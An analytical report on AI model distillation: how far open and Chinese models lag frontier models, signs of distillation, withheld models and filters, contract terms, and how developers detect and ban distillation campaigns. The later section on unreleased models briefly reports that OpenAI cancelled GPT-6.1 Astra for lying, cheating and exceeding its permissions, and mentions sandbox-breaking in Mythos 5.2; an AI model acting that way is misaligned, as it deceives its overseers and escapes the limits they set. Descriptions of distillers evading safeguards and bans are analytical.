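As before, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar capability well. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the available results, so it can rate models that weren't all run on the same benchmarks.

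For each day from January to 28 May 2026, Epoch found the best open-weight model and then the latest date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. The test is lenient, because the open model only has to come out ahead in 5% of recalculations with resampled benchmark results. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months.

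The average difference in scores was 8 ECI points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag can therefore look like four months or twice that on the same index. Eight points is also close to the 7.4-point difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

Training compute and capability are also only loosely related in Epoch's data. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although it calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Grok 4, with perhaps 86 times K2.5's training compute, scored 147.4. Differences in training methods can evidently matter as much as a several-fold saving from distillation.

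Epoch thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on. In mid-2026, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind across eight private benchmarks, compared with four to six months on nine public ones. These lags measure the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each of a series of scores. Faulty hosting could explain part of the difference, because it can lower a model's scores and evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret.

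Government tests have given conflicting results on whether the lag is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports on an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI found the model closer to GPT-5 than to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which DeepSeek had presented as roughly its equals. That put it about eight months behind the leading American models, though it was nearly level with them in mathematics. CAISI also found that the gap between the US and China was widening.

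Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the opposite trend. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute's briefing covers only cyber tasks, which NDTV doesn't mention. CAISI also tested mathematics, science, software development and abstract reasoning.

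| Comparison | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 |
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open and closed models, mid-2026 | public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Open and closed models, mid-2026 | private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | ECI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
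| DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | CAISI's tests in five fields | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | UK AISI's cyber tests | 4–7 |

The average lag for Chinese models also comes from Epoch AI. It is longer than the open-model figures partly because Chinese developers were much further behind until mid-2024.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Kimi K3 is the best test case because Moonshot allegedly distilled Fable 5 to develop it, and because it has far more capacity to learn from a teacher than the small student models in earlier experiments.

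Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). But 24 of the 35 tested either vision or multi-step (agentic) tasks. None tested hacking or very long documents, and few required serious mathematics.

Independent tests also gave mixed results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of cyber test. In one, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. In the other, they attacked a simulated company network in a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

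| Measure | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science), as reported by Moonshot | 93.5% | 92.6% (Fable 5) |
| ECI, scaling01's preliminary estimate for K3 | 155.5 | 160 (Fable 5) |
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 (average of the best) |
| Average progress through the network attack | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 of 32 (average of the best) |

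K3 matched Fable 5 on GPQA but achieved none of the most serious browser exploits. It still did better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, and completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get from them.

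K3's lag also depends on the index. On ECI, scaling01 places it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index puts the lag at only 1.2 to 1.6 months, but 58% of its weight goes to agentic tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a score of 60 on that index for both K3 and Zhipu's later GLM-5.3, compared with 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5.

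By late November, the gap looked much wider. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Artificial Analysis revised the index in September, so K3.1 Pro's 47 isn't comparable with K3's earlier 60. But Fable 5.2 and K3.1 Pro were scored on the same version, and the 18-point gap between them makes it hard to argue that Chinese developers had permanently caught up by the summer.

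### Why the lag doesn't measure distillation

The clearest test would be to train the same frontier-scale model twice, with and without a closed model's outputs, and compare the results. No developer has published such an experiment. The second run would cost as much as training another leading model, and it would be hard to keep web text generated by closed models out of the training data for the version without distillation.

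Even then, the answer would depend on what the developer did instead of distilling. It could train without the closed model's outputs, or it could spend the same money on human experts, traces from an open-weight teacher or more RL. The first comparison shows how much the outputs contribute. A company deciding whether to distil needs the second, which would probably show a smaller benefit.

Without such an experiment, analysts look for signs of distillation in the pattern of scores. scaling01 argues that safety filters stop distillers from copying much about hacking or dangerous chemistry and biology, so a heavily distilled model should be unusually weak in those areas. K3's cyber results seem to fit, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain them. But a developer that never distilled could produce the same pattern by focusing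 on the coding and office tasks its customers pay for. K3 also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Safety filters can't explain that weakness, because closed models answer math questions freely.

GLM-5.3 is some evidence for the explanation based on priorities. In Zhipu's own tests, cybersecurity was one of the areas where GLM-5.3 improved most over GLM-5.2, and the company delayed releasing the weights because of the risk. If Zhipu improved these skills through its own training, the earlier weakness may have reflected its priorities. But Zhipu may instead have found a way around the filters, and we can't tell which from the scores.

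It is equally hard to tell why a model does better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* attributes this pattern to distillation, arguing that distilled models do well at common tasks and poorly at rare ones, and says it would be very surprising if GLM-5.2 were not heavily distilled from Claude Opus. Repeated RL on benchmark-like problems could have the same effect. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for Zhipu's success is that the company is very good at its work. Zhipu's GLM series dates to 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

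The timing of progress is also inconclusive. scaling01 finds that Chinese developers have gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and considers distillation a possible cause. But the analysis covers only the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, which could exaggerate the trend, and ECI shows no similar catch-up. Chinese developers could also be gaining faster because repeating known advances is easier than making new ones.

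Anthropic's new safeguards don't provide a clean test of how much distillation matters. If they work as well as the company says, and distillation matters a lot, Chinese models should fall further behind. The November scores seem to fit that prediction, but Ahmed lists export controls and immature Chinese chips as causes alongside the crackdown on distillation. Moonshot could also have trained K3.1 Pro on answers it collected before the safeguards took effect, so any effect of the crackdown may not yet be visible.

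### Telling a student from its teacher

Another approach is to compare the models' writing. Epoch describes an analysis of words and phrases that suggests DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's text to Gemini's. Epoch is unsure how much weight to give this, partly because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's data.

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, measured how much distillation makes a student write like its teacher. The main test used a Qwen model with 3 billion weights as the teacher and one with 500 million as the student, which trained on the teacher's answers to 4,000 prompts. A Llama model then saw one answer from each and had to pick out the teacher's. Hasan measured its success as:

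$$\text{advantage} = \left|\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

An advantage of zero means the judge is guessing. The judge's advantage fell from 0.158 before distillation to 0.081 afterwards, so the student became harder, but not impossible, to identify.

These figures cover only prompts for which the judge chose the same model in both answer orders, which was 64% of prompts before distillation and 53% after. Counting the rest as guesses reduces the advantage to about 0.10 before distillation and 0.04 after, or 54% accuracy for the distilled student. The remaining differences were clearest in formatting, technical subjects and replies to prompts with typos or confusing instructions.

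The first 500 of 4,000 training answers produced about 60% of the student's gain in similarity to the teacher. The average similarity between their answers rose from 0.788 before training to 0.834 after 500 answers and 0.862 after 4,000, on a scale where 1 means that two answers have the same measured meaning.

Hasan's judge had only 3 billion weights and might fail to detect errors in a well-written technical answer. Its advantage could therefore fall a lot without the student becoming much more capable, as happened with the human raters in 2023. A student can also outperform its teacher on a test while writing quite differently, especially after its own RL. Resemblance can help investigators identify whose text a model trained on, but it is a poor measure of how much capability the model gained from that text.

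## Models and capabilities that never reach public outputs

A student model can learn only from what the teacher's service returns. A developer can keep a model off its service, block some of the model's answers, or release it months after its own staff start using it.

### Models that outsiders can't query

TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a preview version of Mythos to about 150 organisations in April. A rival outside that group couldn't buy the preview's answers from Anthropic and would have needed one of the 150 to share or leak them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 replaced the preview on 9 June for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Ordinary customers got Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards.

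Access to Mythos has widened since then. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for verified access. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers can use the latest version, Mythos 5.2, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without that verification. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector security teams (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Each new group of users gives a rival another possible source of saved transcripts, but none of these routes is like opening thousands of anonymous accounts.

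OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to customers. It had planned to launch the model in October, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI cancelled the launch in late September because the model didn't reliably stay within the tasks and permissions it had been given. Outsiders could still query GPT-6 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 Astra can do everything GPT-6.1 Astra could, the cancellation delayed distillers by two to seven weeks.

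The public has some of another OpenAI model's outputs but can't request more. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a program can check. Anyone can train on them. Assuming 20,000 tokens each, they would total about 14 million tokens, compared with 10 million for the thousand reasoning traces behind s1, assuming 10,000 tokens each. But a student model learns less from finished proofs than from reasoning traces, and a distiller can't choose the questions or have the unreleased model grade the student's work.

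Some internal models mainly help to build other models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from METR's report, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October respectively. Staff who used the most capable one said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5. These figures are weak evidence of the real effect because they come from informal polls and interviews.

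In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi says that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3 and presumes that a stronger internal model in the Mythos 5.2 safety document is Model 4. If so, customers got a version of Model 3 in November while Model 4 was still internal. Other developers have such models too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

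A developer could also use an internal model only as a teacher, to write training data for the models it sells or to grade their attempts. Rivals would then be distilling a student of the best model, and would miss whatever that student had failed to learn. It is hard to tell how much Anthropic does this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details risked "handing out a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

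Outsiders sometimes have access to unreleased models. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that selected partners were using Fable 5.2 before its launch. On launch day, the start-up Physical Superintelligence published a proof in quantum computing theory and credited a "non-public Anthropic model". Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that this was Fable 5.2.

### Capabilities behind filters

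Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, as were versions 5 and 5.1. They differ in their safeguards. Fable uses classifiers, programs that screen requests, to block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. Opus 4.8, an older model, answers the blocked hacking requests, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests.

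A distiller who asks Fable for an exploit may therefore get a weaker model's answer as well as, or instead of, a refusal. If the distiller doesn't notice the switch, the student trains on Opus's work as though it were Fable's. The loss could be large for a distiller who wants hacking skills. On Anthropic's test of 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, about 150 more flaws than Opus 5.5 found with its safeguards off (81.3%). Blocked hacking requests go to a model older than Opus 5.5. However, the test covers finding flaws, while Fable's filters mainly target attacking systems.

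Filters also change between versions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, according to Help Net Security, which would mean most of the newly allowed requests are harmless. The answers could still help a distiller, because training a model to repair a program's weaknesses also teaches it something about how attackers exploit them.

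OpenAI has similarly restricted Astra. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced requests. According to *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (InfoCity, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, both reached OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber risk, and OpenAI tightened its filters on dangerous requests. Both models are available through the API, so a distiller can collect their spreadsheets, legal documents and ordinary code, but should get much less of their hacking ability.

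Stolen weights don't come with the separate filters, so a thief who trained away the refusals could use whatever information the model contains about a filtered subject.

That isn't true of a skill the developer limited during training. Anthropic held back some of Fable and Mythos 5.2's gains in AI research, such as designing better language models, and says this left the models at about the level of Opus 5.5 in that area. thezvi notes that the early version METR tested was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A distiller can't copy a skill that the released model lacks, and even a thief with the released weights would have to train it back in or find the earlier version.

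### The months before a student is ready

Even when a capability becomes public, a rival has to wait for the release, collect the model's answers and train on them. The table shows these delays on one timeline. Its last two rows are estimates for a rival that starts collecting Fable 5.2's answers on the day of release.

| Date | Event | Newest relevant model a distiller could query |
|---|---|---|
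| April 2026 | Anthropic gives a Mythos preview to about 150 organisations | An older Claude model |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Fable 5, with filters |
| August–September | Anthropic finishes training Model 3 | No version of Model 3 |
| Late September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, with filters |
| September–October | Anthropic finishes training Model 4 | No version of Model 4 |
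| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2, a variant of Model 3 | Fable 5.2, with filters |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, with filters |
| 23 November 2026 to 9 February 2027 | The rival finishes collecting answers | Fable 5.2 or a successor |
| 14 December 2026 to 9 May 2027 | The rival finishes training its student | Fable 5.2 or a successor |

The earlier dates assume two weeks of collecting outputs, as in DeepSeek's alleged July campaign, and three weeks of fine-tuning. Those five weeks are slightly less than the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and Kimi K3. The later dates assume three months of collecting, as in Alibaba's alleged campaign from May to July, and three months of fine-tuning, which Epoch AI suggests as a rough length for a new training run, although it was discussing how rivals copy research methods.

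On these assumptions, the student is ready between two and a half and nine months after Anthropic finished training Model 3. Waiting for the model's release takes up 40 to 100 days of that. A distiller can shorten the rest by training on early answers while it collects more, or by adding the data to a model it has nearly finished. Anthropic's defences may lengthen it. The company now protects all API accounts with a feature that stops distillers from editing Claude's earlier context to extract its reasoning.

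Price is unlikely to cause much delay. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $40 per million output tokens. At that price, 4 billion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1, would cost $160,000.

Comparisons of open and closed models usually leave out the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Epoch measures a four-month lag from the date customers get the closed model. Adding the 40 to 100 days of internal use before that date gives a lag of about five to seven months. This overstates the gap between the companies, because open-weight developers also finish their models some time before releasing them.

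A delay also leaves distillers further behind when the frontier moves faster. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that rate, a nine-month delay equals about 17 months of progress at the old pace. METR gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8 and says the true acceleration could be as low as 1.3. The estimate also depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

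### Whether a student keeps its teacher's safeguards

Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" their teacher's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities can spread without protections. The White House made a stronger claim in April. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, Kratsios alleged in a memo that distillers strip out safety protocols, which implies intent. He seems to have meant more than protection against weapons or hacking, since he complained that removing them undermines mechanisms for keeping models "ideologically neutral" and "truth-seeking".

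Sokhansanj replied in July that too little is known to justify new restrictions. He proposed that CAISI study whether distillation transfers or removes safeguards, whether it materially improves dangerous capabilities, and whether existing open-weight models already provide the same help. He would accept stronger measures if the research found a serious risk.

Anthropic's claim is plausible because of how distillation works. A student can't learn a separate filter from the teacher's text. It could learn to refuse only if the distiller includes refusals in the training data. A company that wants working code has little reason to ask questions Claude won't answer, and would probably discard a refusal as a failed example. A student trained on most coding datasets should therefore learn very little about when to refuse.

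The student won't necessarily be unsafe, because its developer can add safety training, and an open-weight starting model may already refuse some requests. Anthropic's February post reports no test of a distilled model. A useful test would compare how often the same student helps with dangerous requests when trained with and without the teacher's answers.

The missing safeguards matter most if the student has also acquired the teacher's dangerous capabilities, and filters make that less likely. Kimi K3 achieved none of the most serious browser exploits, which is consistent with this. But a developer that filters out hacking still sells general programming help, and a student that gets better at programming is easier to train later to attack software. The filters therefore reduce the danger Anthropic describes without removing it, and CAISI would need to measure capabilities as well as refusals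 to know how much danger remains.

### Whether withholding models widens the gap

Epoch AI points out that frontier developers could keep their strongest models for themselves or selected customers, which would make it hard for companies with less computing power to keep up by distilling. It also expects frontier companies to benefit from using their best models in their own research. In April, Epoch thought this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. METR's November finding that AI probably accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that this advantage has become considerably more important, at least at Anthropic.

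The blog Interconnected takes the opposite view. Its author, who visited most of the leading Chinese AI developers in 2026, expects that a complete end to distillation would be "a temporary setback for some labs". He argues that distillation mainly makes up for a shortage of good training data. Independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax need it most because they can buy little good data in China, while developers inside large technology companies can use data from their parent companies' other businesses. He thinks China could build a data industry fairly easily if demand rose, whereas making its own advanced chip-making machines is difficult.

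Anthropic's later accusations weaken his distinction between independent developers and those inside large companies. Writing around the middle of 2026, he said Anthropic would already have named the large companies if it had caught them. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the biggest distillation campaign it had reported, and Xiaomi of another. If Anthropic is right, both companies used Claude even though they may not have needed it.

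The effect of withholding models probably depends on how long developers withhold them. If developers release each model three months later than they otherwise would, rivals get the same answers three months later, which adds at most about three months to the part of their lag that depends on distillation. A permanent restriction could set rivals back further, because they would never see what the best models can do, though they could still distill the models on sale and spend some of their money on human experts.

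A developer also loses sales when it withholds a model. Anthropic cut Fable's price by a fifth in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, claiming that it beat the strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. As long as the two companies compete this closely for customers, neither can easily keep a model off the market for long just to stop Chinese companies from distilling it.

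## Restrictions on who may use frontier models

A developer that sells access to a model can decide who may buy it and what customers may do with the outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic do this through contracts, bans on customers in certain countries or with certain owners, identity checks and account closures.

### What the contracts forbid

Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic own the answers they receive but may not use them to compete with the company that supplied them. OpenAI's rule appears in its consumer terms and its *Europe Terms of Use*, with a version for businesses in its *Services Agreement*. Anthropic's equivalent appears in its consumer terms and its *Commercial Terms of Service*.

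| Customer | What the customer may not do | Exception in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI, businesses | Use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | A "Permitted Exception" |
| Anthropic, individuals | Develop competing products or services, including by training AI models | None |
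| Anthropic, businesses | Use the service to build a competing product or service, including by training competing models | What Anthropic expressly approves |

OpenAI's rule covers competing models, and Google's rule for Gemini is about as narrow. Anthropic's is wider because it covers competing products of any kind. Anthropic sells a programming tool, Claude Code, so a start-up that builds its own programming tool on Claude might break the rule, read literally, without training a model. The wording for individuals is also unclear because it gives training "any" AI model as an example of developing a competing product, so a hobbyist can't be sure whether a home-made spam filter counts.

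Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits customers to train tools that sort, summarise or search text, but not general-purpose chatbots. It also prohibits using outputs as "training targets". Suppose a shop has Claude label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, then trains a small model to predict the labels. The model sorts text, but the labels are training targets, so the guidance seems both to permit and to prohibit this. Anthropic presumably means to ban only competing models, but a cautious company would ask for written permission.

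OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which seem to predate the Services Agreement, listed two exceptions. Customers could use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. They could also use outputs to train models that classify or organise data, such as the shop's review classifier, as long as they didn't distribute or sell the models.

Such rules used to worry American academics and small developers of open models. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the worry died down later in 2024 and that no action has been taken against any of the smaller model builders. The ban therefore covers many more people than closed-model developers have pursued, and the others depend on those developers continuing not to enforce it.

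A developer doesn't have to prove distillation to cut off a customer. Anthropic may suspend a business account if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rule against distillation, and can end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Business customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use Claude.

### Countries and owners

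OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. It had never officially offered its services there, and it said only that it was blocking traffic from places it didn't support.

A ban based on location doesn't stop a Chinese company from getting access through an office in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries such as China. It gave distillation as one reason, and also said that such companies could be compelled to share data with their governments and could use its models in ways that served hostile militaries. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed its restrictions on China simply to national security.

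A ban based on ownership works only if the developer knows who owns the customer. The reselling service that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax has no obvious links to that company and doesn't disclose its parent.

### Identity checks and limits on volume

Anthropic can require customers to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. After the campaigns it disclosed in February, it tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It generally requires verification before customers can use the full hacking and biology capabilities of its strongest models.

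Developers also limit how much each account can use in a given time. OpenAI forbids individual customers to circumvent these limits or to extract outputs automatically. But the limits slow, rather than stop, a distiller that can open more accounts. With a limit of 100 requests a day, the peak traffic that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. Such a limit would seriously hinder distillers, but it would also hinder programmers who let Claude work through long tasks, since each step is a separate request.

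Even a limit of 100 requests a day per account would not have stopped the campaign Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi, which averaged about 13 requests a day from each of roughly 1,500 accounts.

### Rivals that lost access

Developers have also cut off competitors that did not hide their identity. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced access for Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI and also mentioned a shortage of computing power, but neither reason was distillation. The OpenAI deal fell through, and Windsurf regained full access after another company bought it.

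In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before GPT-5 launched, in breach of the ban on building competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This case is closer to distillation because the same clause forbids training on Claude's answers, but Anthropic didn't publicly accuse OpenAI of collecting them in bulk.

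A year later, OpenAI said it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, another programming tool. As with Windsurf, this followed a change of owner, in this case Cursor's purchase by SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the Grok models.

Competition alone can explain these decisions, because a developer may not want to supply the best feature of a rival's product. Distillation could also be a reasonable concern, because customers' code and the model's answers pass through the tool's servers. A rival that owns the tool could save a large collection of real programming sessions without sending any requests of its own.

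### How developers recognise a campaign

CNAS sorts the signs of distillation into four kinds. The table adds examples that Anthropic and the American agencies have published.

| Kind of signal | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Thousands of very similar requests for the same narrow skill |
| Identity | Many accounts that share a payment method |
| Network | Traffic from a country that doesn't match the account's registration |
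| Behaviour | A new account that immediately uses its maximum, or many accounts that act in step |

Providers can rarely identify a distiller from a single request. Anthropic's approximation of a typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which an ordinary customer might well write too. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times, which suggested that software was spreading one workload across them.

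Constant use is another sign, though automated customer-service systems also run day and night. It is more suspicious on a subscription meant for one person, so the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing each subscriber's usage with their subscription and looking for traffic on the scale of a whole company.

Providers also can't be sure from the content of requests whether a customer is distilling their model. The Frontier Model Forum says detection is a significant technical challenge because each of the common distillation methods also has harmless uses. A bank might ask Claude to grade thousands of answers from its own chatbot before releasing the chatbot, and the requests could look just like those of a distiller collecting rewards for reinforcement learning.

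Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time, so it can act against the whole network. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Investigators can also start from the finished student model. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. In the technical sense, a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, and a student trained on that text can pick it up. If Bessent meant the word in this sense, the watermarks could help show which model wrote the training text, but not who collected the text or how.

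### What each company can see

A developer can easily see requests sent to its own API, but customers can also reach the same model by other routes. This table summarises CNAS's account of four of these.

| Route | What the intermediary sees | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | No intermediary | All four kinds of signal |
| Cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft | All four kinds | Little or possibly nothing |
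| Routing service, such as OpenRouter | Who the customer is | The prompts sent to its API, often under the router's identity |
| Unauthorised reseller | Depends on its role | The prompts sent to its API, under a false or borrowed identity |

A customer who uses Claude through Amazon sends requests to Amazon, which promises not to share them or the answers with the model's developer. Privacy is one of the main things cloud companies sell, so they can't easily drop that promise to help catch distillers. They also have less reason to try because, as CNAS points out, their business doesn't depend on any one developer staying ahead, and the big three cloud companies also offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

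Routing services choose among several developers' models for a customer, to get a better price or avoid an outage. OpenRouter lets customers limit themselves to models whose developers permit distillation, but this setting is optional. A distiller can also run free routing software on its own computers, in which case no outside company has a record linking the requests.

Suppose a distiller sends 40,000 similar requests a day, split equally among a developer's API, two cloud companies and a routing service that forwards its share to a third cloud company. Each host receives 10,000. If each investigates only when it receives 20,000 similar requests a day, none will investigate unless they combine their counts.

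### Sharing the signals

The Frontier Model Forum has begun to help its members share information about distillation. According to CNAS, xAI, a leading American developer, was not a member as of June 2026. CNAS wants the Forum to admit xAI and to include routing services in this information sharing. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

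Companies hesitate to share more because they are unsure what the law allows. CNAS says the doubts concern competition law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers. CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes, as they already do to remove terrorist content. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, so two companies with the same hash can tell they received the same text without showing it to each other.

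Distillers vary their prompts, and changing even one word completely changes an ordinary hash. The companies would need to share either codes that stay similar when texts are similar, or hashes of things that change less often, such as payment details. Similarity-based codes would produce more false matches, because many honest customers start from the same published prompt templates as distillers.

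### Whether bans reduce collection

Resellers expect to lose accounts to bans. CNAS found that CloseAI, which calls itself Asia's largest AI transfer platform for businesses, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. CloseAI claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, though it has a reason to exaggerate.

Bans add less to the cost of each request when the reseller uses each account heavily. Suppose a replacement account costs $50 and lasts a week. At 850 requests a day, as in Alibaba's alleged campaign, it handles about 6,000 requests, and bans add less than a cent to each. At six a day, roughly the rate Anthropic reported for requests relayed by Moonshot, it handles about 40, and bans add more than a dollar to each. But heavy use also makes an account easier to detect. A reseller can keep distillation requests per account low and offset some of the added cost by selling the rest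 of each account's capacity to ordinary customers.

Public figures provide little evidence that account checks alone have worked. Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges when it announced tighter checks in February. The five campaigns for which it published counts in September totaled about 190 million. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but these figures don't suggest that the checks had greatly reduced collection by the summer.

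Keeping a model away from the general public seems to work better. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos preview. It might have missed an attempt that used an approved customer's account, but the contrast with its publicly available models is large.

Safeguards on what a model returns may also help. Anthropic credits new safeguards for the 90 to 99% reduction it claimed in October. But distillers can switch to other models. When Fable's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to collect hacking skills, Zhipu turned to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose these because they considered the safeguards weaker.

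### Routes that account bans don't reach

A company that buys transcripts of Claude conversations doesn't need its own Claude account. Anthropic's terms forbid business customers from helping others train a competing model, which should cover an app that knowingly sells its users' conversations for that purpose. But Anthropic has to find the app first, and banning it doesn't recover the transcripts. Fedasiuk concludes that nobody can enforce a technical ban on distillation, because any legitimate customer can turn saved answers into training data.

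The buyer can't choose the questions, however, so bought transcripts are more useful to a company that wants a broad sample of programming work than to one that wants to teach its model a specific skill it lacks.

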